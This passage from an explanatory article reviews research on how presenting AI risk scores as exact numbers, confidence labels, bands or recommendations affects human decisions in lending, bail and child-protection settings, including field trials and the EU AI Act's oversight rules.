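| Confident | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |

The score is calibrated, since 30 of 100 applicants repay at the lower score and 80 of 100 at the higher. The officer's impression is also informative, because 56% of applicants repay when the officer is confident and 50% when the officer is doubtful. But when the officer is doubtful, applicants with the higher score are less likely to repay than those with the lower score. The best decisions are right in 79% of cases, but they require a doubtful officer to approve applicants with a score of 30% and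 deny those with a score of 80%. An officer who never treats better evidence as a reason to deny can be right in at most 77% of cases.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose recording the person's confidence first and then calibrating the score separately for each level of confidence, a technique called multicalibration. A doubtful officer would see 60% and 40% instead of 30% and 80%, and a confident officer would see 22.5% and 90%. An officer who followed these numbers would make the best decisions. Unlike exaggerated scores, each new number is the true repayment rate for applicants with that score and that first impression.

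The drawback is that the bank has to collect a judgment on every case before showing the score, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did for most decisions in their trial.

The 2023 paper offers this theory partly to explain why Vodrahalli and colleagues found that uncalibrated confidence helped. But exaggeration keeps the scores in the same order, so the doubtful officer in the example would still be limited to 77%. Pooling the scores could not raise that limit either. Underweighting is therefore a more likely reason that exaggeration helped.

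*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the theory in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile and guessed the colour of the picked card. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

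Three groups of about 100 players had the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw different selections of cards. In the badly aligned group, the selection tended to understate how red a pile was when it was redder than the AI's probability implied, and to overstate it when the pile was less red. The selection was unbiased in one of the other groups and biased in the opposite direction in the other.

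When players first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected themselves at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly aligned group. But this effect came from changing the players' evidence, not the AI's message. Players in the badly aligned group disagreed with the AI less often, so it had fewer chances to correct them.

A fourth group saw the same misleading selections as the badly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities using data from 302 other players. Recalibration made players about 2 percentage points more likely to end with the better guess. The evidence for this gain was strong when players' first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. Recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, so a more thorough version might help more.

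### Labels instead of numbers

Some systems show a label such as "high confidence" instead of a number. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The label was appropriate on eight puzzles ("high" for a right answer or "low" for a wrong one), misleading on seven, and "medium" on the other five.

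With appropriate labels, the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points with misleading labels. This does not show how people would respond to a well-calibrated AI compared with a poorly calibrated one, because everyone saw both kinds of label from the same AI and was not told which were misleading. Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label was appropriate, which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that they could partly tell the difference. Still, much of the gap could come from people following advice labelled "high" confidence and dismissing advice labelled "low", which helps when the label is appropriate. The researchers' measure of how often people rejected correct advice was 5.96 for "low" labels and 0.53 for "high" ones. The appropriate and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone,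 so differences in difficulty could have affected the comparison.

Fregosi and colleagues present their findings as a warning against exaggerating an AI's confidence, which Vodrahalli and colleagues tested. The warning applies only partly, because exaggeration still makes more reliable advice look more reliable, whereas the misleading labels made it look less reliable. But exaggeration also makes an AI look more confident when it is wrong, and participants in the puzzle experiment often accepted wrong answers labeled "high".

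Fregosi and colleagues chose labels because people interpret percentages differently. They note that some studies treat 75% as high confidence and others as medium. This is a reason to expect labels to work better than numbers, but their experiment did not test this because no group saw numbers.

The paper cites two medical studies. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan studied how numeric and textual confidence affects clinicians' reliance on an AI. Cao, Liu and Huang studied medical image diagnosis and found that the way an AI presents its uncertainty can change how much people rely on it. As the paper describes them, neither finding shows which format leads to better diagnoses. If a label makes doctors follow an AI more often, their decisions improve only if, in those additional cases, the AI is right more often than the doctors would have been.

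Other experiments add information to a recommendation but change more than how precise it is. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people in the UK judged whether a text contained a theme. One group saw only a yes-or-no recommendation, while another also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. Any difference between these two groups could come from either addition.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared showing people a recommendation alone, evidence alone and both together. It measured the average squared error of their probability estimates (the Brier score), so lower is better. People scored 0.173 with only the recommendation, 0.185 with only the evidence, 0.201 with both and 0.200 with no help. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), so they are at most a weak hint that showing people less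 information improves their estimates.

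## Coarse scores in courts, lending and child protection

Many American courts, mortgage companies and child-protection agencies already give their staff a band or a recommendation instead of a precise score. Their records show how professionals respond when decisions have real consequences, which the experiments with loan specialists and fact-checkers could not show. But agencies seldom change how finely they report a score without changing something else too, so most of this evidence shows whether people decide better with a particular tool than without it. Only a few studies provide evidence about the bands themselves.

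### Who sets the bands

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess people awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. The version in force from March 2011 to mid-2013 was a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for facts such as an earlier failure to appear in court. The state's pretrial agency built the checklist from its own records and called 0–5 points low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) explains that a court officer told the judge the risk level over the phone, but not the points. From June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

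Albright treats the legislature's cut-off as a policy choice by a state that wanted judges to be more lenient, rather than something that followed from the predictions. About 90% of cases scored below the cut-off of 14, but judges had been setting bail without money in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend bail without money only for scores below 4.

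The table compares this tool with four others.

| Tool | Underlying score | What the decision-maker sees | Who chose the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail checklist | 0–24 points | Low, moderate or high; from June 2011, also a recommendation for the lower two levels | Pretrial agency (levels), legislature (recommendation) |
| Bail tool in a mid-Atlantic city | 0–73 points for missing court, 0–30 for a new arrest | Two scores from 1 to 6, and a recommendation | The city |
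| Public Safety Assessment | Points for nine risk factors | Two scores with six levels, a yes-or-no flag for violence, and a recommendation | Its developers (scores), with local policy shaping the recommendation |
| Colorado child-protection tool | Probability that a child will enter foster care within two years | A score from 1 to 20, with no recommendation | Its developers, following two earlier tools |
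| Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter | Credit risk of a mortgage | "Approve" or "refer with caution", and whether the loan is eligible | Fannie Mae |

Fannie Mae's mortgage software gives lenders a recommendation that covers both a loan's credit risk and whether it meets Fannie Mae's other rules. "Approve/Ineligible" means that Fannie Mae accepts the credit risk but the loan breaks another rule, for example because it is too large. A lender can still assess some "Refer with caution" loans by hand, so that result is not a denial. The cut-offs reflect how much risk Fannie Mae is willing to buy, and different cut-offs might help a lender's staff make better decisions.

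The designers of these tools appear to have chosen their bands to fit past data, local policy or earlier tools, without first testing how people respond to different bands.

### Kentucky: a new recommendation with the same prediction

Kentucky's law let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. The checklist and its three risk levels stayed the same, but from June 2011 judges also heard a recommendation in low- and moderate-risk cases. High-risk cases got no recommendation, so Albright used them to estimate what would have happened in the other cases without one. The comparison covered about 131,000 cases.

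Among low- and moderate-risk cases, the share in which judges did not require money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk cases.

Albright then compared cases on either side of the cut-off. After the reform, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient when a defendant scored just below 14 than when the score was 14 or just above. Some of this gap came from the labels "moderate" and "high", and some from prior felony convictions, which are more common just above the cut-off. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is therefore attributed to the recommendation itself.

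The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. To allow for this, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. With that correction, the recommendation's effect at the higher boundary is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40% of the rate at which judges were lenient there. The 80% figure is uncertain because Albright had less than three months of data from before the reform.

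Another check avoids the problem almost entirely by focusing on defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk factors, for whom the label "low risk" gave the judge no new information. Judges were already lenient in 66% of these cases, and the recommendation still raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

These results are hard to explain if a recommendation only conveys information. Albright argues that it makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's theory about the fear of overruling an AI, but there are other possible explanations. Judges had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation, though a few words were enough, and some may have deferred to the law.

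Evidence from elections supports the blame explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. How often defendants missed court or committed new crimes changed little.

The Kentucky study measures judges' decisions but not the quality of those decisions. It shows that adding a recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction stays the same, and that the recommendation moves them in the direction the designer chose. A bank that prints "approve" next to a score should expect a similar effect, which could make its lending decisions better or worse.

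The change in bail decisions also may not have reduced incarceration. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that such reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

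### Jumps at the edge of a band

Researchers can measure a label's effect by comparing people just above and just below the score at which it changes. Albright cites a 2018 study by the economist Bo Cowgill, *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, which used this method and found that changing the risk label affected criminal proceedings. In Kentucky, the label changed from low to moderate risk between 5 and 6 points. Defendants with either score received the same recommendation after the reform, but crossing that boundary still changed the chance of lenient bail by almost 10 percentage points.

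If judges had heard the points, a one-point difference would probably have mattered much less, so the jump is fairly direct evidence that bands change decisions. It is not evidence of whether the bands made those decisions better. A judge who heard the exact points might have treated the two defendants more alike, but might also have misjudged how much a 6 differs from a 12.

In Albright's data, judges were about as lenient at 6 points as at 13 within the moderate level, where the label hid the difference in score. Within the low level, they became less lenient as the points rose from 0 to 5, although they heard the same label each time. Albright suggests that a judge can easily recognise someone with no criminal history during a short phone call, but struggles to tell a defendant with several risk factors from one with a few more.

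### A randomised trial with a judge in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. The judge decided between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) first analysed the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) used slightly updated interim data to measure whether the assessment made the judge's decisions more accurate.

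Nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved after a signature bond. A judge's mistake is therefore recorded when someone given a signature bond misses court or commits a crime, but not when someone who would have caused no trouble is required to post cash. Because the assessment is randomly assigned, the share of defendants who would cause no trouble after a signature bond is the same in the groups with and without it, apart from chance. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these defendants in one group, the judge must be requiring cash from fewer of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore calculate how the total number of mistakes differs between the groups, though not the number in either.

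| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge gave a signature bond, recommendation was cash | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash, recommendation was a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The assessment increased the judge's agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0), but the judge's error rate did not change. Greater agreement was unlikely to help, because the recommendations alone did worse than the judge. They called for cash bail too often for people who would have caused no trouble. In the loan trial, the AI was much more accurate than the specialists, so following it more often improved their decisions.

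The trial provides little evidence about coarsening because the judge saw the six-level scores, the violence flag and the recommendation either all together or not at all. It did not test whether a precise probability, or the scores without the recommendation, would have done better or worse. The results also come from a single judge.

Two later projects use trial data to look for better recommendation rules. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County data to search for a rule that would, with high probability, lead to better outcomes than the existing one. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah. It estimates the best rule while adjusting for everything the judges could see, including the police's written account of each arrest. Such work could let designers base recommendations on their results, not only on past data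 about defendants.

### Judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where a tool groups detailed points into scores from 1 to 6. The tool recommends release, with or without regular check-ins, for about 84% of defendants. Release rates drop sharply where the recommendation changes from release to detention, but judges often override it, both to release and to detain.

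To find out whether these overrides help, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Some of those defendants had been detained, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges. They could do this because the court assigns judges more or less at random.

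Overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Almost 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The better judges reported paying more attention to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considers. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant's violent crime.

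These figures depend heavily on the estimates for detained defendants. If the analysis didn't use the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several estimation methods.

The two bail studies seem to disagree about whether judges or algorithms decide better because they test different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well the algorithm ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendations as they stand, and a harsh cut-off can make these inaccurate even when the ranking is good. A court that finds its recommendations inaccurate should therefore check the cut-off before abandoning the score.

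Angelova and colleagues did not vary what judges saw, so their study does not show whether a coarser or finer score would help. Their findings suggest that no single message would suit all judges. Most judges had information the algorithm lacked but used it badly. A message that persuaded them to override the algorithm less often would have improved their decisions, but it could have made the best judges' decisions worse.

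### A child-protection trial with 20 bands

The most encouraging field trial showed social workers a fairly fine-grained score without a recommendation. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) worked with a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in one group but not in the other.

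The score summarises a family's past contact with the authorities but leaves out the new allegation, so the teams always had important information that the score did not reflect. State law could also require them to investigate even when a child's score was low, for example after a clear report of sexual abuse.

Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% when teams could see the score, and an index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. Grimon and Mills had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them, and although all six fell, none of the individual declines was statistically significant at the 5% level. When teams tried to see the score but the system was temporarily down, children fared about the same as those in the control group.

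The teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than uninvestigated children in the control group, and the rate at which investigators found injuries was 5 percentage points higher than the control group's 6%. Family structure and recent changes appear more often in the meeting notes when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider the new allegation.

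The researchers also simulated rules that would have taken some decisions away from the teams. If the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, outcomes would probably have been no better than when the teams decided with the score, even under assumptions that favour the algorithm. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. Requiring an investigation only at the top of the scale would have added little, because teams with the tool already found most of the children in danger. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool and 0.1 above it with the tool.

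This result fits the fact-checking trial better than the loan trial. People with a lot of residual information did well with a detailed score and no instruction to follow it. But this trial compared a 20-band score with no score, so a coarser message might have worked as well. Grimon and Mills leave how to present the score to future research, and they cannot rule out that any number would have reminded teams to think about family history.

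The screen also gave the probability that a child would enter foster care, which rose from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The last five steps on the scale therefore covered a much larger increase in risk than the first fourteen. The workers knew this, but appear to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20. If an agency shows both a band and a probability, its staff might use only the band.

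### Similar people, different treatment

Any system of bands puts some people with nearly identical scores into different bands. Showing exact scores doesn't solve this if every decision-maker applies the same cut-off, but when decision-makers also use their own evidence, exact scores make the difference in how those people are treated much smaller.

In the earlier illustration with evenly spread scores and files, suppose that two applicants have scores of 0.49 and 0.51 and that the officers reason correctly. With exact scores, officers approve 48.5% of applicants like the first and 51.5% of those like the second. With a yes-or-no message and a threshold of 0.50, they approve 25% and 75%. The gap in approval rates grows from 3 to 50 percentage points, although the difference in risk is two percentage points in both cases.

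A bank that cares only about the number of correct decisions may accept this, since mistakes about applicants near the threshold cost little on average. Applicants have more reason to object, because a trivial change, such as one more month in a job, could move a score from 0.49 to 0.51 and reverse the recommendation. A middle band with no recommendation would replace this jump with two smaller ones.

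### Marginal cases that look like clear ones

A list of yes-or-no recommendations doesn't show which cases were close to the cutoff, so a supervisor can't use it to find an officer's hardest decisions. The officer can't see which cases are close either. In Kentucky, judges heard the same word, "moderate", for a defendant with 6 points and for one with 13, who was one point away from losing the recommendation for lenient bail.

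The organisation can largely solve the supervisor's problem by storing the exact score and letting reviewers see it after the decision. This doesn't help officers who have useful evidence of their own, because they, like the fact-checkers, need to know which cases are close before they decide.

### Contesting a score that nobody shows

People can challenge a score more easily if they know what went into it. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes a defendant named Loomis who objected to a risk model's use of gender. He lost because the court accepted that gender made the model more accurate, but he could object only because he knew the model used gender. Critics of bail algorithms often complain of secrecy. Pilar Weiss, who directs the advocacy group Community Justice Exchange, told The Intercept that in many places risk assessment had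 become "a totally political, manipulated, secret process".

Bands can also hide which errors are worth contesting. Suppose Kentucky's records wrongly list a missed court date for two defendants, adding two points to each score and bringing them to 14 and 20. Correcting the error would move the first defendant to moderate risk, with a recommendation for lenient bail, but leave the second at high risk. A lawyer told only that both clients are "high risk" wouldn't know which correction would change the recommendation.

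The usual reply is that the rule can be public and the organisation can keep the score for appeals. The bail tool in the mid-Atlantic city is a partial example. Judges see only the scores from 1 to 6, but their report lists every risk factor, and their training lets them work out the detailed points. A bank could likewise hide the score from the officer who decides and disclose it to an applicant who appeals.

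This reply works better for loans than for bail. An applicant can appeal a denial from home, but a defendant may wait in jail. Kentucky's judges also made their decisions in a few minutes. The reply also requires people to know about the score. In the Colorado county, families the teams did not investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. The full list of facts the algorithm could use is public, but the designers and the county have agreed to keep secret which ones it does use.

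Publishing a rule doesn't justify it either. Kentucky set its cut-off in a public law, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether it should be 14 points, 4 or somewhere in between.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system.

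These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for credit scoring in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

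Article 14 does not specify whether the person overseeing an AI system must see an exact score. A lender could argue that staff interpret "above 50%" more reliably than "57%", and the loan trial gives some support for that. A critic could answer that nobody can oversee a system properly without knowing how close each case was to the cutoff. The article also warns only about relying on AI too much, while the loan specialists and the fact-checkers mostly relied on it too little. A yes-or-no message that makes staff follow the AI more often might therefore improve their decisions, but a regulator could still see it as a source of automation bias. A lender could better defend using such a message if it could show that staff still overrode it when they had good reason to.
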